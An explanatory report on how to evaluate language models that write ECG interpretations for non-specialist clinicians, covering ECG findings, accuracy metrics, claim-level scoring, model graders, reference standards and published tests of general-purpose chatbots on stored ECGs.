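# Safety and reliability requirements for generative AI that reads ECGs for non-specialist clinicians

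## What an ECG reading contains and who acts on it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a graph of the heart's electrical activity, measured as small voltage changes by electrodes on the skin. The standard 12-lead ECG lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. Doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks and rhythm disturbances, to check the heart before surgery and to judge whether a drug is safe to give. For decades, ECG machines have printed a computer's interpretation beside the tracing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write an interpretation in ordinary prose from an image of the tracing. These interpretations matter most to clinicians who act on ECGs but aren't cardiologists, such as emergency residents (doctors still in specialist training), family doctors, nurses and paramedics. They could benefit most from a good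 interpretation, but they are also the least able to notice when one is wrong. It is an open question whether anyone can show that the text is safe for them to use, and answering it starts with establishing what an ECG reading has to get right.

### What the recording shows

A lead is a view of the heart given by the voltage between two points on the body, or between one point and an average of several. Lead I compares the left arm with the right arm, so movement in the left leg disturbs other leads but leaves lead I clean. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) includes a tracing with this pattern. The machine had labelled it atrial flutter, a rhythm disturbance, but the clean lead I showed that the signal came from the left leg.

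Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on the ECG. A small P wave appears as the upper chambers (atria) activate, followed by a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers (ventricles) activate and a rounded T wave as the ventricles recover. The stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave is the ST segment. A full reading covers eight things.

| Item | What the reader looks for | Usual adult finding |
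|---|---|---|
| Rate | Heartbeats per minute | 60 to 100 |
| Rhythm | Where each beat starts, and how regularly beats come | Sinus rhythm: a normal P wave before every QRS complex |
| Axis | Average direction of electrical activity in the ventricles | −30° to +90° |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex | 120 to 200 ms |
| QRS duration | Time the ventricles take to activate | Under 120 ms |
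| QTc interval | Time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, adjusted for heart rate | Below about 450 ms in men, 460 ms in women |
| ST segment | Height above or below the baseline | Level, or nearly so |
| T wave | Direction and shape | Upright in most leads |

The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so readers convert the measured value to a QTc, the value it would have at 60 beats per minute. Bazett's formula divides the QT by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. For a QT of 400 ms at 100 beats per minute, or 0.6 seconds between beats, Bazett's formula gives 516 ms and Fridericia's gives 474 ms. Many clinicians treat 500 ms as a danger threshold, so the choice of formula determines whether this tracing exceeds it. Prescribers therefore need the written interpretation to state the formula along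 with the number.

### Three findings that change treatment

In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting, so the ECG shows no P waves and the beats come irregularly. Clots can form in the atria and travel to the brain, so the finding prompts clinicians to consider anticoagulants, which prevent clots and thereby strokes. These drugs can also cause major bleeding, which Lindow and colleagues put at 2.9 to 4.3 events per 100 patients per year. That risk is worth taking only if the drug lowers the patient's stroke risk, and a patient wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation takes on the bleeding risk without that benefit.

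A long QTc makes a fast, sometimes fatal ventricular rhythm more likely, and some antibiotics, antipsychotics and heart drugs lengthen the QTc further. A clinician who sees a long QTc therefore chooses a different drug or corrects the patient's potassium first. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* (van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues, 2023) describes ECGs at a Dutch university hospital that clinicians had ordered to learn whether they could change a patient's medication. A reading that omits the QTc does not answer that question, however well it describes the rest of the ECG.

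Signs of an acutely blocked coronary artery call for emergency angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart, finds the blockage and usually reopens it. Guidelines recommend an ECG and a diagnosis within ten minutes of first medical contact, and American guidance sets a 90-minute target for reopening the artery. The classic sign is elevation of the ST segment, and this kind of heart attack is usually called ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI). Inflammation around the heart and several harmless patterns also raise the ST segment. The standard millimetre criteria also miss many blockages; *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) reports that they detect only about 43% of acute ones. A patient whose ECG is correctly read as "no STEMI" may still need angiography immediately. Many emergency physicians therefore now use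 the term occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) for a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked artery, whether or not the ST segment meets the criteria.

### From the machine to the overread

*Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence at a large emergency department in Massachusetts. A technician or triage nurse records the ECG, and the machine produces a preliminary interpretation in real time. An emergency physician looks at the page immediately, and it then goes into the chart for whichever doctor sees the patient. Later, a cardiologist enters the final interpretation in the medical record. This last step, in which a qualified reader reviews and corrects the preliminary interpretation, is called the overread.

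The delay before an overread varies widely. In van de Leur and colleagues' hospital, a cardiologist or cardiology resident overreads every ECG from other departments within 24 hours, or sooner if a colleague asks. A 24-hour wait is short enough to stop an unnecessary anticoagulant but far too long for a patient with a blocked artery.

Elsewhere, no specialist reads the ECG unless someone asks. In the 31 primary care centres that Lindow and colleagues studied in southern Sweden, the family doctor had to correct the machine's errors. Over six months, the machines labelled 988 patients' ECGs as atrial fibrillation or flutter, and 89 of those labels were wrong. The family doctor's interpretation was available in 77 of the 89 records, and in 36 of those 77 the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need; five later got the right diagnosis, at follow-up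 or from the regional anticoagulation service. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

Schläpfer and Wellens (2017), in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, call overreading by an experienced reader essential, and the number of corrections supports this. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* that physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles altered 31.3% of 159,630 machine reports between 2011 and 2023. Any change of wording counted, so the figure overstates the errors. The rate fell to 18.4% in 2023, by which time nearly all the machines ran the newest software. Physicians added "prolonged QT interval" more often than any other term, in 2,565 reports. They removed "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the altered reports that contained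 it. The study covered only reports that a physician had reviewed.

Stanley (2025) reports that certain British emergency departments no longer require a clinician to interpret some categories of ECG, partly to spare staff whom colleagues already interrupt every four to ten minutes. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that ECGs the machine calls "normal" or "otherwise normal" can wait until a doctor sees the patient, because none of the 2,275 triage patients with such ECGs turned out to have a STEMI. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a specialist site devoted largely to missed blockages, disputes this, noting that 4% of patients who went for emergency angiography and had a culprit blockage had a triage ECG that the computer had labelled normal. Both figures can be right, because blocked arteries are rare among people with a "normal" printout (Deutsch and colleagues' patients had a median age of 47, and nearly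 all went home), so a series of 2,275 can easily contain none. But a department deciding whose ECG may wait needs to know how many heart attacks would be treated later under the policy, and only the second figure bears on that.

### The measures

Akar and colleagues showed 36 ECGs to five emergency specialists and five emergency residents and took each group's majority vote. Angiography, which the study treated as the truth (the reference standard), had found an acute blockage in 24 of the patients and none in the other 12.

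*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with a condition whom the reader flags. The specialists flagged 16 of the 24 blockages, or 67%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the reader does not flag. The specialists left 11 of these 12 patients unflagged, or 92%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of those two figures, here 79%. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward always giving the more common answer. Two thirds of these ECGs came from patients with a blockage, so someone who answered "yes" every time would get 67% of them right but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The residents got 21 of 36 right, or 58%, which is worse than always answering "yes". Their balanced accuracy was 56%.

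*Positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct. The specialists answered "yes" 17 times and were right 16 times, or 94%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Van de Leur and colleagues ran a triage program on the ECGs of 1,013 ordinary hospital patients, very few of whom had an acute problem. The program had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 94% for acute cases, both better than the specialists' figures on their own task. It flagged 82 patients as acute, but only about 22 of them were, so its positive predictive value was 27%. Anyone who buys a tool because of its high sensitivity and specificity should expect many false alarms when the condition is rare.

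*Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose two readers each call half of 100 ECGs normal, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement on 50. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.8. The Polish study *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.8 for specially trained medical students and cardiologists who read the same 30 ECGs.

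### How well clinicians read ECGs unaided

Any tool has to improve on the accuracy its users achieve alone. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations*, a 2020 systematic review by Cook and colleagues, covered 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. NEJM Journal Watch gives the pooled accuracy as 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Training helped, but median accuracy afterwards was still only 67%.

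Newer results fall in the same range. In *Proficiency of South African intern doctors in recognising ischaemia on an electrocardiogram* (Naidoo, Havenga and Morris, 2025), 164 interns averaged 60.1% on signs of ischaemia. When 1,206 health professionals each read 30 ECGs with common findings, primary care physicians identified 58% of the findings and nurses 47%. Saudi family doctors did poorly overall in *Electrocardiogram Interpretation Competency of Primary Health Care Physicians*. They were best at recognising atrial fibrillation and acute heart attacks, but a normal ECG was among the patterns they recognised least, which would make it hard for them to spot a false alarm.

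Two of the three findings above are hard for specialists too. In *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms*, McCabe and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 79% among physicians, with no significant difference between emergency physicians and cardiologists after adjusting for experience. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites earlier work reporting that most doctors, including many cardiologists, cannot reliably tell a long QT interval from a normal one.

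These percentages call for caution because the tests behind them are weak. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* reports that researchers mostly devised the tests ad hoc, with about ten questions each, and usually took expert consensus as the right answer. Accuracy in the reviewed studies ranged from 4% to 95%. Clinicians may also make fewer errors in daily practice than on tests, probably because test writers favour difficult tracings. In *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients*, an expert panel reviewed ECGs from family doctors' practices and disagreed with 16.2% of the interpretations and 11.7% of the management decisions. So a program's score of 80% on one set of ECGs does not show that it reads them better than the cardiologists who scored 75% on another. A valid comparison requires the program and the cardiologists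 to read the same tracings.

### Four kinds of software

The oldest kind of automated ECG reader is the rule-based program inside the ECG machine. It measures the waves and intervals in the digital voltage signal, compares them with fixed thresholds and prints the measurements with stock phrases such as "sinus rhythm". GE's Marquette 12SL, the program at Cedars-Sinai and in Massachusetts, is a widely used example. Fixed thresholds work well for textbook patterns but poorly for subtle ones. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test on 200 prehospital ECGs in which one such program raised no false alarms among 100 patients without a STEMI but missed 42 of the 100 who had one. Kraik and colleagues tested a different machine on 526 people and judged about 39% of its interpretations wrong in some respect.

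A task-specific ECG network learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules, and it returns a label or a score with no prose. DELTAnet, the triage program in van de Leur and colleagues' study, learned from 336,835 ECGs. It classifies the raw signal as normal, abnormal but not acute, subacute, or acute. Queen of Hearts, which Akar and colleagues tested, takes an image and returns a yes or no for acute coronary blockage, with a confidence score. The same image always produces the same answer. Neither program can report a finding outside its list, which limits both its usefulness and the ways it can mislead.

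ECG-language models learn from recordings paired with text, and they generate text as output. *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms* (2026) describes one of them, ECG-GPT, which was trained on 2.9 million ECGs and their accompanying diagnosis statements from a large American health system. The model takes in an image of a 12-lead ECG in any layout. Its encoder converts the image into numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into diagnostic statements.

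General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take an image and typed text, and respond in prose to whatever the user asks. Their makers sell them for every use, which complicates their legal status as medical devices. Their answers depend on how the question is worded and can differ when the same question is repeated. Akar and colleagues therefore submitted each ECG to ChatGPT and Gemini five times, in separate sessions.

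The first two kinds of product differ from the last two in how they can be tested. An engineer can list every statement that a rule-based program or a task-specific network can produce and check each against patients. The last two produce free text, for which no such list exists. Free text may contain an invented finding, which the recording does not support, or an omission, which is a finding present in the recording but missing from the text.

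### Scarce experts and text that users cannot check

The case for software that writes ECG reports is strongest where cardiologists are few. The ECG-GPT paper describes expert interpretation as a major bottleneck in low-resource settings. Clinics there often lack even the rule-based printout, so a specialist has to look at every tracing. A nurse who has only a paper tracing can't use a program that needs the raw signal, but can use a model that accepts a photograph. A written report can also include information that a label leaves out, such as how findings relate to one another or which of them is urgent. Residents scored 56% in the pooled studies, so even an imperfect tool could do better than the clinician holding the ECG.

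The danger comes from that same 56%. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* notes that clinicians with relatively little ECG experience already review millions of automatic interpretations a year, and that false positives are a particular worry. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. One of the Swedish tracings that the machine mislabelled as atrial fibrillation had small P waves before most beats, clearest in lead V1. A cardiologist who looked there would have rejected the diagnosis. A language model that made the same mistake could add a fluent sentence saying that P waves are absent, and a family doctor who cannot find small P waves in V1 would read that sentence as confirmation. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a text that never mentions the QTc gives its reader no reason to measure it.

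## How to score an ECG interpretation written as prose

An evaluator can score a program that returns labels by counting correct answers. DELTAnet, the Dutch triage network, has four possible outputs, and each is either right or wrong for a given patient. A written interpretation has no fixed set of outputs and may mention anything from a misplaced electrode to a rare inherited syndrome. Omissions are also ambiguous, because if a text leaves out the QTc, the interval may be normal or the model may never have assessed it. Prose can also express degrees of certainty that a yes-or-no label cannot. For example, "inferior infarct", "possible inferior infarct" and "cannot exclude inferior infarct" are different claims about the same tracing.

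### Scores that count shared words

Developers of report-writing models often avoid these difficulties by measuring how closely the output's wording matches a reference report. BLEU measures what share of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises output that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE emphasises the share of the reference that also appears in the output. Its common variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and usually combines that sequence's share of each text into one score. BERTScore does not need exact matches. It uses a language model to convert each word into a list of numbers that reflects the word's context, then measures how close each word's numbers are to those of its nearest counterpart in the other text.

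Suppose the reference is "Atrial fibrillation, ventricular rate 110. No acute ST elevation." and the output drops only the word "No". All 8 output words appear in the 9-word reference, so single-word precision is perfect, and the length penalty lowers BLEU only to 0.88. The table compares this output with a correct paraphrase.

| Output | Words found in the reference | BLEU (single words) | BLEU (runs of up to four) | ROUGE-L |
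|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atrial fibrillation, ventricular rate 110. Acute ST elevation." | 8 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| "AF at 110 beats per minute, ST segments not elevated." | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 |

The second output is correct, but the first could send a patient for an unnecessary emergency angiogram. The first would also score above the average ROUGE-L of 0.69 that Das, Ahon and colleagues (2026) report for ECG-LENS, a recent report-writing model. BERTScore would score the paraphrase more fairly, because it treats "AF" and "atrial fibrillation" as close in meaning. It would penalize the missing "No" only slightly, since the other eight words still have exact matches in nearly the same context.

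Stock phrasing can also let useless reports score well. *Electrocardiogram Report Generation and Question Answering via Retrieval-Augmented Self-Supervised Modeling* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) included two deliberately useless methods in its comparison. One gave each patient a report picked at random and still had a BERTScore of 0.58. The other gave every patient the most common report. On one of the two datasets, it had a ROUGE score of 0.40, higher than all three trained baseline models and slightly lower than the paper's own system, which scored 0.44.

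CT researchers have met the same problem. *DiffVP* (2026) warns that reports with opposite diagnostic meanings can get similar overlap scores, and *CTest-Metric* (2026) cites evidence that even advanced metrics can correlate poorly with experts' ratings. Overlap scores can show that a model has learned the style of ECG reports, but not that a report is safe to act on.

### Scoring claim by claim

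The usable alternative is to score claims instead of words. The evaluator splits the text into single claims, keeping each negation attached to the finding it negates. The reference above contains three claims: atrial fibrillation is present, the ventricular rate is 110, and acute ST elevation is absent. The evaluator then maps each claim to a named finding, so that "AF" and "irregular rhythm without P waves" both become atrial fibrillation. Finally, the evaluator compares the findings with the reference standard. The output without "No" has two claims right and one reversed.

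Splitting the text into separate findings helps mainly by showing where an interpretation failed. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram et al., 2026) introduces a checker that extracts the findings from a text and writes code to look for each one in the recorded signal. In tests on existing clinical notes, splitting raised the share of notes confirmed in full only from 63% to 67%. But it also produced a separate result for each finding, and the checker confirmed 83% of them.

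Mapping can be done by people or by software. In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026), people who did not know the correct answers mapped the narrative outputs by hand. Das and colleagues trained four classifiers to extract diagnostic labels from both the output and the reference. Their score, F1-ECGBERT, is the F1 of the two sets of labels, which is high only when the output contains most of the reference's labels and few others. It handles paraphrase much better than BLEU, but anything outside the label list, such as a wrong heart rate or a dangerous recommendation, does not affect it.

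In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to map answers to fixed categories. They instructed it to extract categories such as "normal" and to ignore numbers (supplement, *ECG-LLM Foundation Model for ECG-Based Cardiac Reasoning*). An answer that calls the QTc normal but gives the wrong value would therefore pass.

Once the claims are mapped, the evaluator sorts the errors by type. The examples here are invented.

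| Class of error | Reference standard | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No ST elevation | "ST elevation in V2 to V4" |
| Omission | QTc 510 ms | No mention of the QTc |
| Wrong location or severity | ST elevation in II, III and aVF | "ST elevation in V1 to V3" |
| Wrong measurement | QRS duration 150 ms | "QRS duration 90 ms" |
| Contradiction | Atrial fibrillation | "Atrial fibrillation, with a P wave before every QRS complex" |
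| Unsafe advice | Chest pain with new ST elevation | "Repeat the ECG at a routine appointment" |

Evaluators need to define the boundaries between these error classes before they see any outputs. ST elevation reported in the wrong leads could count as one error of location, or as an omission in one place and an invention in another, and the choice changes the totals. Measurements need a tolerance, because some of the mismatches that Xu and colleagues reviewed arose from a QRS duration of 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms, a difference with no clinical meaning. A QTc claim can be compared only with a value from the same correction formula.

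The explanation should be scored as well as the final diagnosis, even though the diagnosis is what the clinician acts on. Xu and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, the accuracy of the final answer correlated only weakly (r = 0.18) with whether the waveform features in the explanation were really there. A family doctor who can't find those features on the tracing has no way to tell whether the mistake is the model's or their own.

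### Silence and hedging

Soubh and colleagues counted a finding as present only if the text stated it explicitly and unequivocally, and as negative if the text omitted it or described it ambiguously. This rule has a large effect on measured sensitivity. In their set of 70 ECGs, 22 had a prolonged QTc. A model that never mentioned the QTc would have a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, and its accuracy would still be 69%. A model that mentioned the QTc in half of its reports, and was right every time, would have a sensitivity of about 50%. If the evaluator instead excluded the reports that didn't mention the QTc, the same model would have a sensitivity of 100%.

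There is a good argument for scoring an unmentioned abnormality as absent. A nurse who reads a report that doesn't mention the QTc will probably assume it is normal, so leaving out a prolonged QTc has the same effect as calling it normal. But this rule also gives the model credit for true negatives it never stated, and it complicates comparisons. Soubh and colleagues needed it only for narrative outputs, while the general-purpose models answered nine explicit questions and had little chance to omit a finding. A difference in sensitivity between the two groups therefore reflects both skill at reading ECGs and how completely a model reports what it finds.

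It is better to report missing answers separately. Selivanov and colleagues give a missing rate for each measurement, which was zero for heart rate, 1.3% for QRS duration and 19% for the elasticity of the descending aorta. These rates also include vague answers, because their software skipped any that called something abnormal without giving a category. These were replies to direct questions, so an unprompted report would probably leave out more. For such reports, the evaluator can list in advance the items every report must cover, such as the eight in a full reading, and count a missing item as an omission even when the patient's value is normal.

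The reference also may not cover every claim in the output. Selivanov and colleagues neither rewarded nor penalised statements about measurements outside the question. This is fair when the extra statement is true, but it also leaves invented ones unpenalised, and a non-specialist cannot check them. When the reference doesn't cover a claim, someone has to check it against the tracing.

Evaluators need a separate rule for hedged claims. Soubh and colleagues would count "possible atrial fibrillation" as negative, whereas Selivanov and colleagues instructed their grader to treat "possible" and "probable" leniently. Suppose 20 patients have atrial fibrillation, and the text states it outright for 12, calls it possible for 5 and omits it for 3. Sensitivity is 60% if hedges count as negative and 85% if they count as positive. The same rule must also apply to patients without the condition, or a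 model could improve its score by calling every diagnosis possible. Reporting results under both rules is more honest than choosing one.

Hedged mentions of urgent findings should count as positive. A paramedic who reads "possible acute infarction" ought to call for help, so the hedged finding has the same consequences as a definite one, whether it is right or wrong. Evaluators should also check whether "probable" findings are right more often than "possible" ones, because otherwise the choice between the two words gives the reader no information.

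In one test, Selivanov and colleagues let the model answer freely and then asked it for a final yes or no. This makes scoring easy, but it tests the yes or no rather than the free-text answer that a clinician using the tool would read.

### Weighting errors by harm

Simple claim counts treat minor and dangerous errors alike. If two reports each miss one of ten claims, both score 90%, even if one misses a slight axis deviation and the other misses ST elevation from a blocked artery. Selivanov and colleagues criticize overlap scores for the same defect. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can justify their diagnoses step by step, acknowledges that its scores do not weight findings by severity or certainty.

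Clinicians should set a weight for each type of error before they see any output, based on what the intended user would do after reading the error. Errors that would delay emergency treatment or lead the user to start a dangerous drug get the highest weight. Errors that would lead to an unnecessary repeat ECG get a lower weight, and those that would change nothing get the lowest. The weights depend on the user because a cardiologist would probably notice at a glance that an interpretation had omitted ST elevation, while the same omission could lead a nurse to send the patient back to the waiting room.

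Evaluators should publish a count of critical errors alongside the weighted score, because an average lets many harmless successes offset one dangerous error. If the claim about ST elevation has a weight of 10 and the nine other claims have a weight of 1 each, a report that gets only the ST elevation claim wrong scores 9 out of 19, or 47%. That score barely changes the mean of a thousand mostly normal ECGs. Evaluators should also state the kind of each critical error and the number of patients who were at risk of it.

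### Language models as graders

Claim-by-claim scoring takes experts a long time, so developers increasingly use another language model to do it. Selivanov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to score each report from 0 to 2 on correctness, completeness and specificity. Specificity measured whether the reference supported the findings in the output.

The choice of grader can change the score substantially. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two graders, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, using a rubric that counts any diagnosis scoring above zero as correct. One interpretation correctly identified the rhythm and a conduction delay, but also reported an inferior infarct, lateral ischaemia (poor blood supply to the side wall of the heart) and left main coronary artery disease, none of which the reference supported. GPT-4o grouped the findings into two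 items and gave both some credit, for an accuracy of 100%. DeepSeek listed four items and gave credit for one, for an accuracy of 25%. In another case, the interpretation called an ECG normal although the reference described signs of ischaemia or infarction, and GPT-4o commented that it mostly matched on rhythm.

Jin and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek is the better grader. Its stricter verdicts look more sensible in the three cases they present, but these are too few to establish its accuracy. DeepSeek also wrote part of the text used to train their own model, so it may favour that model's style. To address this, the team repeated the evaluation with a third grader, GLM-5. Their model still ranked first for diagnostic accuracy, but some scores changed considerably, with one medical model rising from 17% to 28%. Four cardiologists also rated 100 cases, but they used different criteria and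 a five-point scale, so their ratings do not show whether any of the graders scored individual claims correctly.

The wider evidence on automated graders is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that graders agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A high figure may therefore mean only that the experts disagreed enough for the grader to match one of them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five graders in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the graders' votes helped little. It recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, because good agreement on completeness doesn't imply good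 agreement on safety.

A grader for ECG reports should match a panel of physicians on every class of error, especially the critical ones. Evaluators should also test it on errors they have planted. Xu and colleagues tested their signal checker this way by reversing descriptions in the notes, such as changing ST elevation to ST depression. The checker fully confirmed 67% of the original notes, but it still fully confirmed 12% of the altered ones. Deleting "No" from a few hundred reports would be an easy test of the same kind.

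### What counts as the truth

All of this assumes that the reference standard is correct. The easiest reference to obtain is the original clinical report, because hospitals already hold hundreds of thousands of them. Agreement with these reports can show that a model writes what that hospital's system would have written. Whether it can show more depends on who wrote the reports, and users of the data are sometimes mistaken about who did.

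MIMIC-IV-ECG is one of the most widely used public ECG collections. Cardiologists wrote reports for a little over 600,000 of its roughly 800,000 recordings, but the public release does not include the text of those reports (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023). The text it does include came from the ECG machines, according to its data dictionary. Yet *MEETI* (2025), a dataset built on the same recordings, describes them as paired with expert reports. Selivanov and colleagues do identify the text as the device's diagnosis, and they used device diagnoses as the reference for both this collection and UK Biobank, a large British research cohort.

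When the reference interpretation is machine-generated, its errors distort the score. In the Swedish primary care study, 89 of 988 machine labels of atrial fibrillation or flutter were wrong. Against those labels, a perfect reader would score 91%, with all 89 corrections counted as omissions, while a copy of the machine's program would score 100%. A model trained on machine-written interpretations is likely to repeat the machine's habitual mistakes, and testing it against more of them would count those mistakes as correct. A cardiologist's overread removes some of these errors, but others can remain because the cardiologist starts from the machine's wording.

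Cleaning the reference text makes it consistent but does not correct mistakes in the original diagnosis. Das and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite the reports in their dataset into standard phrases, and a cardiologist checked that the rewriting preserved the findings. A cardiologist who reviewed a sample of the finished model's outputs judged 67% of them fully correct, which is a better measure of clinical quality than the overlap scores.

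Expert consensus is a stronger standard. In Soubh and colleagues' study, two physicians read every ECG independently, measured the intervals by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was perfect for rhythm (a kappa of 1.00) and lower for ST changes (0.80). Scoring against such a consensus can show whether a text matches what careful specialists see on the tracing. It can't show that a model reads ST segments better than specialists do, because any disagreement is scored as the model's error. It also can't establish whether an artery was acutely blocked, since specialists miss about a third of acute blockages. The physicians answered nine set questions, so they would have to reread the ECG to check a free-text claim about anything else.

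Experts are also useful for auditing the reference. When physicians in Xu and colleagues' study reviewed the notes that the checker had failed to confirm, they unanimously attributed the failure to an error in the note in 17% of cases. Most of the other failures came from the tool that locates the waves in the signal. Xu and colleagues describe the notes as cardiologists', but they took them from MIMIC-IV-ECG. Unless they had access to the unreleased cardiologists' reports, the errors were in machine-generated notes.

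Only evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the ECG, such as the result of angiography or an ultrasound scan of the heart, can show that a model detects disease that experts overlook. Selivanov and colleagues compared their model's answers with ultrasound results for 5,442 ECGs and with measurements from cardiac MRI. Akar and colleagues used angiography in the same way.

Scoring an interpretation against outside facts, such as angiography results, also has limits. Angiography can confirm a blocked artery but not the statement that lead V2 shows ST elevation, so a report can give the right diagnosis, cite invented ECG findings and still pass. Some blockages don't show on the ECG, and an artery can reopen between the recording and the angiogram. Doctors also send only selected patients for angiography, so evaluators have no angiography result for most people with a normal-looking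 ECG.

A single report may need several reference standards. For example, a report might read "Atrial fibrillation, QTc 510 ms, acute inferior infarction; refer for emergency angiography." Independent experts can determine the rhythm, and manual measurement with a stated correction formula can determine the QTc. Checking the infarction requires angiography and the patient's later course. The advice to refer cannot be checked against the tracing, so clinicians have to judge it against guidelines and what the user could have known at the time.

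## Tests of general-purpose models on stored ECGs

The simplest way to test a general-purpose model is to show it archived ECGs and compare its answers with a reference standard. No patient is at risk, and researchers can give the same tracings to several models and to doctors. Most of the published evidence on how well ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude read ECGs comes from such tests.

A test of whether a model can read ECGs has to give it the tracing itself. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026), a review of work published up to April 2024, reports that ChatGPT-4 interpreted 91% of 40 ECG cases correctly, against 77% for emergency physicians. But *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT-4 received written descriptions of those ECGs and no images. Someone who could read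 ECGs had already found the abnormalities and described them, which is the step a nurse or family doctor needs help with. General-purpose models are relatively strong at the next step, drawing conclusions from the findings. Xu and colleagues found that the conclusions of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted the medical literature well, while models trained on ECG signals were often better at detecting the features of the waveform. Gemini had the best results across the two tasks combined.

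### Common normal answers inflate accuracy

Soubh and colleagues took their 70 ECGs from consecutive patients admitted to a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany, in the first half of June 2025. They removed the machine's measurements and interpretation from each page. In July and August 2025, they submitted the images to ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used the same prompt to ask every model for a lead-by-lead analysis and then for answers to nine questions, most of them yes or no.

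ChatGPT-5 had the highest accuracy, with 493 of 630 answers right (78.3%). A program that ignored the image and always gave the most common answer to each question would get 497 right (79%), because most of these patients were normal on most items. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always giving the most common answer. On this measure, where chance is 50%, ChatGPT-5 scored 61.8%. Claude Opus 4.1 came second on plain accuracy, with 74.6%, and last on balanced accuracy, with 50.1%.

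The table gives the number of ECGs with each abnormality, how many of them the least and most successful models found, and the accuracy of always giving the normal answer.

| Finding | ECGs with it, of 70 | Found by the six models | Accuracy of always answering "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 to 1 | 81% (for the rhythm question) |
| First-degree AV block (long PR interval) | 9 | 0 to 2 | 87% |
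| Prolonged QTc | 22 | 0 to 10 | 69% |
| ST changes suggesting ischaemia | 14 | 0 to 3 | 80% |
| Extra beats from the ventricles | 10 | 0 to 1 | 86% |
| Wide QRS complex (conduction block) | 25 | 9 to 21 | 64% |
| Abnormal axis | 12 | 0 to 8 | 83% |

The ST-segment results show most clearly that a hospital choosing a model by accuracy could favor one that detects no abnormalities. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" for every ECG, so they missed all 14 patients with ST changes but were still 80% accurate. Gemini detected three of the 14, more than any other model, but it also raised 13 false alarms and was 66% accurate.

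No model found more than one of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, and four models found none. With so few cases, a model that found one could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 2% to 44%. Even 44% would be poor for a rhythm that Saudi family doctors working on their own recognised better than most other patterns.

ChatGPT-4 made the opposite error on the QRS complex, calling 41 of the 45 normal ones wide. It also correctly identified 21 of the 25 wide ones. Copilot, which ran on a GPT-4 model, called 31 of the 45 normal ones wide. The paper speed may explain these errors. The German pages used a speed of 50 mm per second, twice that common in many other countries, so every wave looked twice as wide. The prompt stated the speed, but a model that failed to apply it would overestimate the QRS width. Soubh and colleagues did not test that explanation. They suggest more generally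 that the models lose fine detail when they shrink each image and convert it into a limited set of numbers. On a page that shows all 12 leads at 50 mm per second, a PR interval of 220 ms is only one millimetre longer than one of 200 ms.

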